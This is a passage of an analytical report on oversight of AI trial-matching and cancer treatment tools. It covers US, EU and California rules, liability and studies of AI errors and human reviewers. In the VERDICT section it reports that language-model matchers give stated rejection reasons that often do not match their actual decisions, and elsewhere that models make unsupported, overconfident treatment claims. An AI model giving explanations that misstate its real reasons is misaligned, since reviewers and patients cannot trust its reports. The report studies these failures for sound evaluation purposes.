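There is a reasonable case for excluding the software. The nurse is a licensed professional who receives the software's recommendations and can change them before Ruth sees anything, so the advice Ruth receives is the nurse's. The four conditions do not require the professional to treat the patient, meet her or work for a different organisation.

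FDA also does not count licensed practitioners as manufacturers of a medical app if they make it solely for use in their own practice, including by colleagues in a group practice or telehealth network. These practitioners do not have to register or apply to FDA before using the app. This policy could help a remote practice run by oncologists. It is less useful to a software company that hires a nurse, and a company that promoted its software to other practices could not rely on it. The policy only excuses practitioners from a manufacturer's duties and does not change whether the software is a device.

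The first argument against exclusion is that the law describes a professional who uses the software's recommendations in making "a clinical diagnosis or treatment decision", and the nurse may make no such decision. Ruth and her oncologist will decide, and Ruth can't be expected to assess the studies behind the ranking. If the company advertises AI reports to patients and its nurse rarely changes them, FDA could reasonably conclude that the software's recommendations are meant for patients and that the nurse only checks their quality.

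The argument for exclusion is strongest when a clinician reads the records, forms her own view and takes responsibility for the advice, and much weaker when she just clicks "approve" on a finished ranking. A 99% confirmation rate would not by itself prove that clinicians were just approving rankings, but it would be hard to explain otherwise if the median review time were one minute. The question remains open until FDA or a court considers such a service. xCures stated in 2022 that it was submitting its system to FDA.

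Sending the report to the oncologist and the patient at the same time does not fully solve the problem. The FDA accepts that one product can combine device and non-device functions, so the oncologist's version could qualify for the exclusion even if the patient's version does not.

Makers of regulated devices generally have to register with FDA, follow its quality rules and report certain problems. Makers of riskier devices must also submit evidence to the agency before selling them. These duties don't apply to software that falls outside the device definition. A service can therefore avoid FDA scrutiny of its software partly because a professional is able to check it, even if the service hasn't shown that the professional catches the software's errors.

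### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, a medical AI system is still regulated when a person reviews its output. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Software that provides information for treatment decisions usually meets both conditions, so a tool that ranked treatments for Ruth would normally be high-risk.

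The law is less clear about a tool that only finds trials. Its provider could argue that recruiting people for research is not a medical purpose, but that argument would be weaker if the provider advertised the trials as treatment options. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage but does not mention cancer matching.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system makes recommendations for people to act on. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A matching service that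 built its own software would have both sets of duties.

How much Article 14 demands in practice is unsettled. A service might argue that an hour of training on automation bias makes its nurses aware of it. But people who know about the bias can still give in to it, and a regulator could reply that oversight that misses most errors is not effective. The text sets no required detection rate, and it requires two people to confirm a result only for matches from some biometric identification systems. Lawmakers therefore considered a stricter check and reserved it for other uses.

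These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported that month. A treatment-ranking tool would usually fall under the later date. However, in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which Article 14 would not apply to them directly.

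### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a person. Neither is required if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

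The exemption sensibly encourages clinics to have a clinician check what patients receive. Without it, a warning on a letter that a doctor has carefully corrected could make the patient distrust good advice.

The law also encourages the least thorough review that qualifies. It sets no minimum time and does not require the reviewer to compare the message with the patient's records. A nurse could read every word of Ruth's report without noticing that her ATM mutation was missing, and Ruth would still lose the notice that might have led her to question the report. If an expert scientist with no clinical license reviewed it instead, the notice would still be required, even if the scientist found the missing mutation.

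Many matching services may fall outside AB 3030 because they are not health facilities, clinics or doctors' offices. The law could still apply if a California practice used a service's software to write to its own patients. Any service can voluntarily keep the notice and say what the reviewer checked, which would tell the patient more than the law requires.

AB 3030 waives the notice requirement for reviewed reports no matter how many errors the nurses reviewing them would catch. A regulator could instead require evidence of how well the review works. For example, it could have a service add 50 reports with known errors to its nurses' ordinary work and publish how many they caught. If they caught 30, the detection rate would be 60%, and patients could use that figure to decide how much to trust the review.

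### Who is liable when a reviewed suggestion is wrong

Complying with these rules doesn't determine who pays if a patient is harmed. FDA's decision not to regulate some software doesn't establish that the service used it carefully, and AB 3030's exemption only removes the requirement to give a notice.

The treating oncologist remains responsible for the treatment he prescribes. If he gave Ruth an unsuitable off-label drug because a service had ranked it first, the service's review would probably be a weak defense, since he knew her condition and could have checked.

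The reviewer's liability is less certain. In the United States, a malpractice claim usually depends on a professional relationship with the patient, and a reviewer who has never spoken to Ruth may deny having one. The denial is easier to defend if the reviewer only advised the oncologist than if she sent Ruth a personal recommendation. If the reviewer was negligent, her employer would generally be liable as well.

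Ruth might also sue the software's maker. American courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product under product liability law, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A patient would still have to show that the product was defective and caused harm, although the directive lets courts presume some of this in difficult cases.

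Errors of omission would be especially hard to sue over. If the service missed Ruth's ATM mutation, she might have to prove that a trial would have accepted her and that its drug would probably have helped. Few patients with advanced cancer could prove that about an experimental treatment. Only some American states allow claims for losing a chance of a better outcome.

Review records and reviewers' error-detection rates could help either side in court. Notes showing that the nurse opened the source documents and questioned the ranking would support the service, while a log showing that she approved the report in 40 seconds would support Ruth. If a service tests its reviewers and finds that they miss half of the errors, it could use the result to protect future patients, but the result may also be evidence against the service. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the service not to run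 such tests unless the law requires them or limits how claimants can use the results.

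## What accuracy studies show the AI getting wrong before review

A service needs better reviewers if its software is often wrong or if the errors are hard to see in the report. Most of the evidence on these errors comes from hospitals and research groups, not from matching services. Researchers give an AI system the records of past or invented patients and compare its uncorrected output with experts' judgment, so the results show what a reviewer would face.

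Morrison, Sushil and Young (2025), in *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models*, found 31 studies but could seldom compare systems across them because the datasets and measures varied so much. About half of the studies used only synthetic data. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, pooled results from older studies, published up to June 2024, and found that patient-screening tools had a sensitivity of 91%, meaning they missed about 9 in every 100 eligible patients.

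IBM's Watson for Clinical Trial Matching and Watson for Oncology, its product for treatment suggestions, belong to an earlier generation of systems. Morrison and colleagues describe the trial-matching product as rule-based and note that such systems often failed to transfer from one hospital to another.

*From matching to facilitation* argues that matching accuracy is no longer the main obstacle to enrolling patients, and cites an accuracy of 87.3% per criterion for the original TrialGPT. Even if the paper is right about enrollment, reviewers would still have many errors to catch, because software with that accuracy would misjudge seven or eight criteria in a trial that has 60. Many of those mistakes would not change the overall eligibility judgment, but a single wrong exclusion can remove a trial from the list.

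### How TrialGPT 2.0 produces its ranking

TrialGPT 2.0, an example of current matching software, starts from a patient summary, a list of trials and a "matching policy", which is the clinic's written preferences, such as ranking treatment trials above studies that only collect data. If the list has more than 1,500 trials, the system shortens it by turning the patient summary into search queries, finding trials that use the same words or have a similar meaning, and merging the results. For the University of Illinois Cancer Center, this search kept 267 of 1,871 trials by default, so the other 1,604 got no detailed assessment.

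A language model then reads each remaining trial's criteria together. It produces a fit score from 0 to 100 and a confidence estimate from 0 to 1, along with the written rationale and the lists of evidence, conflicts and missing facts. Trials scoring above 90 are labeled "Highly Recommended", those from 80 to 90 "Possible Match", and those below 80 "Low Fit". Trials are ranked by fit score, then by confidence.

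A clear conflict with the trial criteria should lower the fit score, while a missing fact that the trial site could obtain later should lower only the confidence. Fang and colleagues tested this by editing patient summaries. When they changed one fact to make the patient clearly ineligible, the fit score fell sharply. When they deleted a fact the trial depended on, confidence fell, but deleting irrelevant facts made little difference.

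The scores can still mislead when a fact is missing from the summary. Another comparison covered trials that suited the patient's disease but required a different biomarker or one her record did not document. These trials scored far below the ones clinicians recommended. So a PARP inhibitor trial could drop to "Low Fit" for Ruth because a fax was unreadable, even though her tumor has the right mutation.

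### A misread record

Claessens, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, tested the kind of decision Ruth's service has to make. Their study, PANCR-AI, covered 85 patients with advanced pancreatic cancer at one French center. The researchers paired each patient with the pancreatic cancer trials open when a tumor board discussed the case, which gave 341 pairs from 12 trials. Two oncologists judged each pair independently, and a third settled disagreements. Three language models then judged the same pairs from the same tumor board reports.

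| Model | Eligible pairs missed (of 180) | Ineligible pairs accepted (of 161) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 29 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 14 | 12 |

The paper's results table appears to swap the headings for the two kinds of error, but its sensitivities (83.9%, 83.3% and 92.2%) fit the counts above. Mistral's model is much smaller than the other two, but Claessens and colleagues suggest it did best because its training included a lot of French text. All three models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern of errors.

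The models made mistakes about which past medical events still mattered and about recent conditions that had since resolved. Suppose Ruth had an infection in March that cleared in April. Software that treated it as current would wrongly exclude her from a trial that bars people with active infections. The models' answers also differed from the oncologists' more often when a criterion was longer. The models seldom got simple facts wrong, such as age or where the cancer had spread.

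Misreading can also affect treatment advice. *When AI joins the table*, a study of soft tissue sarcoma, describes a model that reported a different genetic change from the one in the patient's record. In another case, a model assumed that a patient still awaiting surgery had already had it, and recommended postoperative radiotherapy. Read on its own, the recommendation would have looked like a reasonable plan for someone who had had surgery.

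Sometimes the software gets the individual facts right but draws the wrong conclusion from them. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. In staging the cancer, GPT-5.1 scored 90 out of 100 for using the relevant evidence but 54 for the staging decision, and no model scored above 56 for that decision. Many trials admit only certain stages, so one staging error could add or remove several matches.

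A reviewer can't tell from the report alone that the AI misread a record, unless the report contradicts itself. She needs the source document, or at least the relevant passage beside each fact. The tumor board reports in PANCR-AI were tidy summaries that doctors had written. Matching services work from hundreds of pages per patient, including faxes, so their software probably misreads more.

### A missing fact treated as known

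Records often lack information needed to check a trial's criteria, so the software needs a way to handle the gaps. In PANCR-AI, when a report did not settle a criterion, both the oncologists and the models decided it in favor of eligibility. "Eligible" therefore meant that nothing in a short report ruled the patient out. This is reasonable for a first screen because the trial site will check later. Claessens and colleagues also left out criteria they could never judge from the reports, such as life expectancy and contraception. For one of the 12 trials, they assessed only 31% of the inclusion criteria.

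Missing facts were also the main problem in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which introduces a trial-matching system called VERDICT. With the language model GPT-5-mini, VERDICT's answer differed from the reference answer on 59 of 363 patient-trial pairs. In 31 of these, it interpreted the criteria correctly but filled a gap in the record differently from the people who set the reference answers. Only 10 of the differences came from misreading the text.

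Giving a model a rule for missing facts doesn't ensure that it follows the rule. The VERDICT researchers wrote such rules and checked how often two other matchers reached the decision the rules required. With the rules in their instructions, the matchers complied in 65% to 68% of cases, about as often as without them. Applying the rules to each criterion separately before asking for a decision raised compliance to between 71% and 81%.

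The harm depends on what the software assumes when a test result is missing. If it assumes that Ruth's kidney function is normal and it isn't, she may spend two weeks arranging a screening visit that ends in rejection. If it assumes the opposite, she may never hear of the trial. A reviewer can easily spot the problem and ask for a blood test if the report includes the note "creatinine not found, assumed normal", but is unlikely to notice it if the report just ticks the criterion.

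### A criterion applied too literally

Specialists interpret written eligibility criteria in light of the trial's purpose. Fang and colleagues examined three University of Illinois tumor board cases in which TrialGPT 2.0 contributed none of the board's final choices.

TrialGPT 2.0 excluded one patient from a trial for people who had not yet had treatment because the patient had received chemotherapy. The clinicians knew that doctors had given the chemotherapy after mistaking the lung tumor for the spread of a different cancer, so the lung cancer itself was effectively untreated. Another patient matched a trial's biomarker well, but the protocol required the cancer to have progressed on a particular drug with no other treatment since, and the patient had received one. The third patient was in poor general health and had advanced dementia, so the system ranked relevant trials low. In all three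 cases, the clinicians kept the trials as options to discuss.

The clinicians may not have been right every time. A trial site might have enforced the rule about intervening treatment and turned the patient away. But discussing the trial meant the site could still be asked, which would have been unlikely if the software had silently removed the trial.

A specialist could spot this kind of error if the report listed rejected trials and the reasons for rejecting them. An oncologist who knew the patient's history would object to a mistaken entry such as "Excluded: prior chemotherapy." Most patients have far too many rejected trials for anyone to read, so a service would need to pick out the near misses, such as trials that match the tumor's biomarker but fail on one criterion.

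### An outdated or closed trial

A trial may close after the software copies a registry but before the patient calls. It may also fill its places for people with pancreatic cancer while staying open to other patients.

The closest evidence is about the websites people use to search for trials. In *Cross sectional analysis of clinical trials search results for cancer patients*, trained navigators searched five sites, including ClinicalTrials.gov. They found out-of-date information, and the sites consistently failed to show which patient groups within a trial were still open. On four of the five sites, the same search did not always return the same number of trials. Matching software that draws on these registries has the same gaps, even if it assesses the patient correctly.

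The clinics using TrialGPT 2.0 refreshed their trial lists every week, which limits the problem of suggesting closed trials. Even so, clinicians raised concerns about its top suggestions, including concerns about trial status. Fang and colleagues do not report how often it suggested a closed trial.

A reader can't tell from the report alone that a trial has closed, although the date of the last registry check would help them judge how much to trust the report. This is one of the easiest errors to catch, since a reviewer can phone the trial site. If nobody does, Ruth may lose several days, and some hope, before the site tells her the trial has closed.

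### An unsupported treatment claim

Treatment suggestions have no answer key, so many researchers measure how often a model agrees with a tumor board. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, which covers cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, models agreed with the board in about 60% to 70% of cases. But the board chose chemotherapy in 77 of 107 decisions, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched the broad type of treatment in 72% of cases.

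Results also depend heavily on the model. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, one small model agreed with the board on 16 of 17 patients and another on 10. The better model also flagged a scan finding that nobody had followed up, and the board changed its recommendation.

An AI can disagree with a tumour board without being wrong. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* compared ChatGPT's and a board's recommendations with written guidelines in 30 cases. The model tended to depart from the guidelines in the same cases as the board, which suggests that those cases called for discretion. There was only one case in which the model departed seriously from the guidelines and the board followed them fully.

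Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, collected 72 real cases from a Brazilian clinic, with equal numbers from each of the four stages. An AI model given the oncologists' decisions wrote about 15 scoring criteria per case, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A response's score was its net points divided by the maximum available. For example, a response that earned 30 of 40 points for good advice but lost 6 for an unsuitable drug would score 24/40, or 0.60.

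The best system scored 0.594. It used Claude Opus 4.8 to direct several AI agents that could search the web and the medical literature, and another agent then checked the facts. Giving models search tools and more independence improved results in some setups and worsened them in others. The score partly reflects the habits of one clinic, and an AI model did the grading, so it does not mean that 59% of the advice was correct. But an oncologist who read responses from a top-performing system found wrong or missing recommendations, faulty justifications, citation errors, outdated claims and overconfidence, even though the system had an automated fact checker.

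Unsupported claims may push patients toward too much treatment. *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* found that every family of models it tested tended to suggest extra steps and more aggressive treatment. In one case, the board thought lymphoma unlikely and planned only to repeat the MRI scans, but the model Gemma described a lymphoma that had resisted treatment and spread to the brain or spinal cord.

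Zhang and colleagues also found that the median model's treatment advice broke at least one patient-specific safety requirement in about 38% of treatment cases. Broad, open-ended questions, the kind a patient asks by typing "What are my options?" into a chatbot, led to worse decisions from all 30 models. Detailed checklists improved the decisions, but the models then made more unsupported statements and followed safety requirements less well.

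An unsupported claim at least appears in the report, so a knowledgeable reviewer may recognise it. Suppose Ruth's report states that PARP inhibitors prolong survival in pancreatic cancer with an ATM mutation and cites a study. A molecular scientist might suspect that the study enrolled only patients with BRCA mutations, but she would have to open it to be sure. A reviewer without that background would have little reason to doubt a confident sentence with a reference.

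### An eligible but unsuitable option

TrialGPT 2.0's developers asked clinicians to label its top suggestions as recommended, eligible but not recommended, or ineligible. They used NIH-TrialBench, a set of 126 invented patients written by 24 NIH investigators, which covers many diseases besides cancer. Patients were eligible for the top-ranked trial in 92% of cases, but clinicians recommended it in only 63%. Even allowing for a few patients who may have had no trial worth recommending, the system ranked first a trial they could join but clinicians didn't recommend for roughly a quarter of patients.

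The clinicians gave familiar reasons in their comments, such as little expected benefit or an imaging study offered to someone who needed treatment. An unsuitable trial does the most harm when it keeps a patient from a better option. If Ruth joined a study that offered her little and required a month without other treatment, her cancer could progress until she was too ill for the trial she should have joined.

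A reviewer with the right expertise can usually spot this error because the report includes the trial's purpose and the main facts about the patient, but a reviewer who checks only the written criteria will miss it.

### A good option left out

In PANCR-AI, all three models left out eligible trials more often than they included ineligible ones. GPT-4.5 made 42 errors, 29 of which were eligible patient-trial pairs that it rejected. A reviewer who perfectly checked every trial on its lists would have corrected the other 13 errors but missed those 29, because the rejected trials weren't on the lists.

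Omissions are also common outside trial matching. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) classified the harm in AI answers to questions about eye disease. Omission accounted for 44.5% of the harmful answers from single models. When several models discussed a case and agreed on an answer, harmful answers were less common, but omission accounted for 60.4% of them. If the same holds in cancer, a service that adds more AI checks will have fewer errors, but a larger share of them will be omissions, which are harder for reviewers to notice.

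NIH-TrialBench allows a direct test of omission because the investigators wrote each invented patient to suit a particular real NIH trial. Fang and colleagues checked whether that trial appeared among a system's top ten out of 1,373 candidates. They averaged the results from 11 NIH institutes and centers, giving each equal weight.

| System | Intended trial in the top ten |
|---|---|
| TrialGPT 2.0 | 70% |
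| Original TrialGPT | 54% |
| ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking | 43% |
| Gemini-3.5 Flash, extended thinking | 21% |

The comparison with chatbots was realistic in that the researchers used the ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini websites. In May 2026, they started a new chat for each patient and asked for ten trials from the NIH Clinical Center's public registry. But the comparison was unequal because the chatbots had to search that registry themselves, while TrialGPT 2.0 already had the full list. The list contained fewer than 1,500 trials, so TrialGPT 2.0 assessed every one. It used GPT-4.1, an older model than either chatbot's, so its advantage probably came from working through the whole list rather than from a more capable model.

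Patients who consult a chatbot alone may miss a suitable trial. ChatGPT left out the intended trial more than half the time and Gemini about four times in five, although a clinician had written the description of the patient. Most patients would describe their own case less precisely. Some of the other trials the chatbots listed may have been good choices, but this measure doesn't count them, and newer versions may do better. Still, a patient who receives ten plausible trials can't tell that a better one is missing. An expert reviewing the list might know of it or run a separate search.

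People reviewing TrialGPT 2.0's list could also overlook trials missing from it, though the problem would be milder. In 95% of the NIH-TrialBench cases, its top ten included at least one trial that clinicians recommended, but in 30% it left out the trial that the investigator had in mind. Many lists therefore looked good despite lacking the intended trial, and a reviewer who finds one suitable trial may stop looking.

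The results for real patients look better but are less informative about omissions. Clinicians reviewed TrialGPT 2.0's top suggestions for 188 past cases and recommended at least one in 91%. In 144 of those cases, the system was choosing from only 17 trials. The clinicians saw only trials that the system had placed in its top category, so the study could not count the good trials the system had left out.

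### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Reviewers depend on the software's reasons because they can't repeat its work. If Ruth's list had 20 trials with 60 criteria each, a full check would require 1,200 judgments. Instead, the reviewer reads the explanations and checks whatever seems doubtful. Morrison and colleagues recommend that systems give a rationale and cite the passages they used, because this helps people correct mistakes.

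That works only if the explanation matches both the record and the decision. A language model can write a convincing explanation for a decision it reached in some other way. Suppose the software rejects a trial for Ruth and gives high bilirubin as the reason. The reviewer sees a newer, normal result, corrects the record and runs the match again. If bilirubin was the only obstacle, the answer should change to "eligible".

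*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* applies this test to language-model matchers. The researchers took rejected patient-trial pairs, edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer applied, and ran the matcher again. The matchers reversed their rejections in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases, depending on the system.

Some of those failures may come from the test itself. An AI model edited the records, and a clinician who audited a sample found that only about 80% of the edits were valid. A matcher might also have rejected a patient for a second reason that it didn't mention. Its explanation would then be incomplete rather than invented, but it would still mislead a reviewer about what kept the patient out of the trial. The patient records were synthetic, and the test covered only rejections, so it doesn't show how often a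 matcher gives false reasons for accepting someone.

VERDICT tries to prevent the mismatch by dividing the work between a language model and a conventional logic program. The language model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logical statements, and marks each fact as observed, assumed under a stated rule, or unknown. The logic program then makes the decision and works out the smallest change that would reverse it. For Ruth, the output might be "eligible, assuming normal creatinine; a result above 1.5 would exclude her". The reasons always match the decision the program draws from those statements, but the program can't correct a fact that the language model missed or mistranslated.

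To check whether explanations matched the record, the researchers also showed a clinician pairs of anonymous explanations, one from VERDICT and one from another matcher, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. VERDICT averaged 5.0 for how well its claims could be traced to the patient's record or a stated assumption, against 4.25 for one rival in a sample of 16 pairs. The clinician found VERDICT's explanation more useful in 13 of those pairs and rated the other three as ties.

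By design, that sample included four pairs in which only the rival had reached the reference answer. The clinician did not prefer the rival's explanation in any of them. VERDICT's explanations may have been useful even when its decision was wrong, because they exposed the assumption behind it. It may also be that a well-organised explanation can win a reviewer over to a wrong answer. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because it recorded which explanation the clinician preferred, not whether the clinician would have approved the decision.

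## Experiments with people reviewing AI trial eligibility judgments

Accuracy studies measure the errors the software makes without human review. To find out what review adds, researchers have to compare people's work on the same records with and without the AI's answers. Two recent experiments did this with cancer patients' records. In one, research staff read long charts and recorded the facts that decide eligibility. In the other, clinicians read short referral notes and judged whether each patient could join each of nine trials. Both took place in research settings rather than at matching services, but the tasks are close to what a service's reviewers do.

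### Research staff reading full charts

In *Human-AI teaming to improve accuracy and efficiency of eligibility criteria prescreening for oncology trials*, Parikh, Kolla, Beothy and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with the charts of 355 past patients with lung or colorectal cancer. The charts came from community oncology practices, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on the website Syfrah (2024), so they were probably more like the records a matching service collects than a research hospital's notes would be.

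The software, from a startup called Mendel, reads scanned documents, picks out medical facts and applies explicit rules to them. The reviewer received a list of the facts the AI had extracted and a ranking of the patients most likely to qualify, according to another copy of the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Assessing the Performance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Augmented Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data*.

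*Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening* (2024) describes the procedure in an interim analysis of the first 74 charts. Two research coordinators reviewed charts in blocks of 20 and saw the AI's annotations only for randomly chosen blocks. For each chart they recorded 13 items, covering cancer type and stage, earlier drug treatment, biomarkers and the tumor's response to treatment. Two or three clinicians set the correct answers without knowing which reviews had used AI. An answer counted as correct only if it matched theirs exactly, so writing "stage III" for "stage IIIA" would presumably have been an error even if it made no difference to the patient's eligibility for any trial.

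In the final analysis, the coordinators got 76.5% of the items right with AI and 71.1% without it. If each chart still had 13 items, that is about ten correct answers per chart instead of nine. In *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*, Parikh reports a larger gain for biomarkers, from 81% to 91%. Loaiza-Bonilla and Beg, in *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching*, also single out staging, meaning the size of the tumor and whether it has reached the lymph nodes or other organs. For ECOG performance status, however, the coordinators were less accurate with the AI.

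These are improvements in recording facts. The coordinators did not have to decide whether a trial was a good idea, so their work was more like the source checks at xCures than its tumor boards. A reviewer could record every fact about Ruth correctly and still approve a trial that would not help her. Even with AI, the coordinators' answers differed from the clinicians' on almost a quarter of the items, so a trained person's check can leave many errors in place.

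### Why the AI saved no time

The average review took 37.4 minutes with AI and 37.8 minutes without it. The researchers had expected the AI to speed up the work, and it seemed to in their interim results, where the median was 34.1 minutes with AI and 43.9 minutes without it.

Mendel announced in 2024 that its software had made prescreening faster and more accurate, Clinical Trials Arena reported. Accuracy at that point was 78.7% with AI and 76.7% without. This ruled out AI-assisted review being more than five percentage points worse, but did not show that it was better overall. The final analysis found a clear gain in accuracy but no time saved. The interim result is still cited, as in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which says a report led by Matthew Guido, one of Parikh's coauthors, showed equal accuracy and much faster processing. That description fits the interim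 figures but not the final ones.

Parikh thinks the coordinators spent less time looking for information and more time checking the AI's work, and that this may have kept them from relying on it too much. If he is right, a service that tells its nurses to review twice as many patients because they now have AI could lose the accuracy gain. The trial did not test this, since nobody pressured the coordinators to finish sooner.

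Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* quotes Parikh's estimate that the improvement could mean 10 to 20 more patients screened each week at a busy cancer center. The study used old, anonymous charts and did not measure how many patients heard about a trial. Reviews took just as long with AI, so staff would not get through more charts, and any extra patients would have to be people they would otherwise have missed.

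### Following the AI when it was wrong and resisting it when it was right

Parikh describes two opposite problems. One is automation bias. In areas where the AI was badly wrong, coordinators did worse when they saw its answers than when they didn't. The unassisted reviews make the evidence for automation bias fairly strong, because coordinators who simply lacked the knowledge to answer should have done equally badly without the AI.

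ECOG status illustrates how this could happen. Suppose a note from the spring describes Ruth as "up and about", and the software suggests a score of 1. A later note says she now spends most of the day in bed. A coordinator working without the software has to read until she finds enough to choose a score, but one who already sees a 1 on her screen can look for support for it, find the spring note and stop before reading the later one.

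In other areas, the AI was right but the coordinators doubted it, and together they did worse than the AI alone. Parikh calls this confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already believes. The result doesn't show why the coordinators rejected correct answers. Some distrust was reasonable, because the AI alone got only 63.5% of items right in the interim analysis, well below either method that involved a coordinator. People who learn that a tool is often wrong about one thing may well stop believing it about another.

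A general warning to staff can't fix both problems, because reviewers need to know which of the AI's answers to distrust. Telling Ruth's reviewer to be more skeptical would help her reject the outdated ECOG score, but it could also lead her to dismiss a correct ATM result she had overlooked in the chart.

### How far to trust the result

Mendel funded the trial but, according to Winship Cancer Institute, had no role in its design, data collection, analysis or interpretation. Parikh disclosed Mendel stock, a consulting role with the company and research funding from it to his institution in *Effect of human-AI teams on oncology prescreening* (Parikh, Kolla and colleagues), the conference abstract of the final analysis. His co-authors reported no relevant relationships. For the interim abstract a year earlier, Parikh had disclosed research funding from Mendel but no stock or consulting work.

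Such interests can affect what researchers choose to study and how they describe it. Here, the clinicians who set the correct answers did not know which reviews had used AI, which limits one way the study could have favored the product. The researchers also published two results unfavorable to Mendel: the AI did not save time, and it reduced ECOG accuracy.

The researchers submitted the registry entry in August 2024, about a month after the study finished, so it can't prove which outcomes they chose in advance. This is a minor concern because they had already named accuracy as the main outcome and time as the second in the interim abstract, while the study was still under way.

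The small number of reviewers is a bigger limitation. With 355 charts, the averages for these two coordinators are fairly precise, but two people are too few to show much about how a third would behave. A nurse who trusts software more readily might lose more on ECOG status and gain more on biomarkers.

### Clinicians judging nine trials per patient

Fang and colleagues tested reviewers on a task closer to trial matching. Clinicians at the National Cancer Institute judged 100 past patients against the same nine cancer trials, for a total of 900 patient-trial pairs. The referral notes averaged only 325 words. For each pair, the clinician rated the patient as eligible, ineligible for now but possibly eligible later, or definitely ineligible.

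One clinician judged the first 50 patients with TrialGPT 2.0's assessments and the other 50 without them, and a second clinician did the reverse. Each of the 900 pairs therefore received one assisted and one unassisted judgment. A third clinician had already judged all the pairs without seeing the AI's output. If all three agreed, their answer became the reference; otherwise, a fourth clinician decided.

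| Who judged | Agreement with the reference | Definitely ineligible, but judged eligible (of 723) | Eligible, but judged definitely ineligible (of 118) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT 2.0 alone | 89.0% | 8 | 3 |
| Clinicians without AI | 94.2% | 14 | 2 |
| Clinicians with AI | 94.0% | 1 | 4 |

The AI made almost no difference to overall agreement, with clinicians making 54 errors with it and 52 without it. But severe errors, in which clinicians confused "eligible" with "definitely ineligible", fell from 16 to 5 with the AI, while milder errors rose from 36 to 49.

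The fall from 14 wrongly approved trials to 1 is the most favorable result for human review in this experiment. TrialGPT 2.0 made eight such errors on its own and the assisted clinicians made only one, so they must have avoided repeating at least seven of the eight. That is a detection rate of at least 88% for this kind of error, which shows that the clinicians were not approving whatever they saw.

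The last column is less encouraging, because assisted clinicians wrongly ruled out four trials that patients could have joined, compared with two for unassisted clinicians. The difference is too small to show that the AI caused harm, but there is no sign that it helped clinicians identify suitable trials that might otherwise be missed. The assisted clinicians also looked at all nine trials, including those the software had rated "Low Fit", which is an advantage that a service's reviewers usually lack.

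Fang and colleagues treated "eligible" as equivalent to the software's "Highly Recommended" label, reasoning that the institute had already chosen nine relevant trials. The experiment therefore didn't test whether clinicians could tell an eligible trial from a recommended one. A diagnostic study that Ruth could join but wouldn't benefit from would have counted as a correct match.

### Six and a half seconds per trial

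With TrialGPT 2.0, the clinicians' decision time fell 55%, from 129.8 to 58.4 seconds per patient. With nine trials per patient, the time per trial fell from about 14.4 to 6.5 seconds. The reduction was similar in both halves of the experiment, and the two clinicians did not differ significantly in speed.

The 6.5-second figure makes sense only because it excludes the time the clinicians spent reading the patient's note beforehand. Nobody can check a patient's source documents that quickly. The clinicians also judged the same nine trials repeatedly, so they probably came to know the criteria well. A reviewer at a matching service may see a trial for the first time when it appears on Ruth's list.

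The share of time saved therefore depends on how long the reading takes. If a short note took two minutes to read, the total time would fall from about 250 to 178 seconds, or 29%. If a nurse needed an hour to read Ruth's records, saving 71 seconds on the decisions would shorten her work by about 2%. This may help explain why Parikh and colleagues, who timed the whole review, found no saving.

*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* reports that an earlier user study of the original TrialGPT found a 42.6% reduction in screening time, but that nobody has yet shown such gains in routine work at trial sites. In a survey by Fang and colleagues, reviewers rated TrialGPT 2.0's content safety at 4.92 out of 5 but its effect on their efficiency at only 3.85. The high safety rating shows that reviewers were comfortable with the output, which is a risk if the output is wrong.

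### How AI-assisted answers entered the reference standard

Fang and colleagues scored the assisted and unassisted judgments against a reference that those same judgments helped to set. When all three clinicians agreed, nobody reviewed the case further, so any mistake they shared counted as correct. This could make both groups look more accurate than they were.

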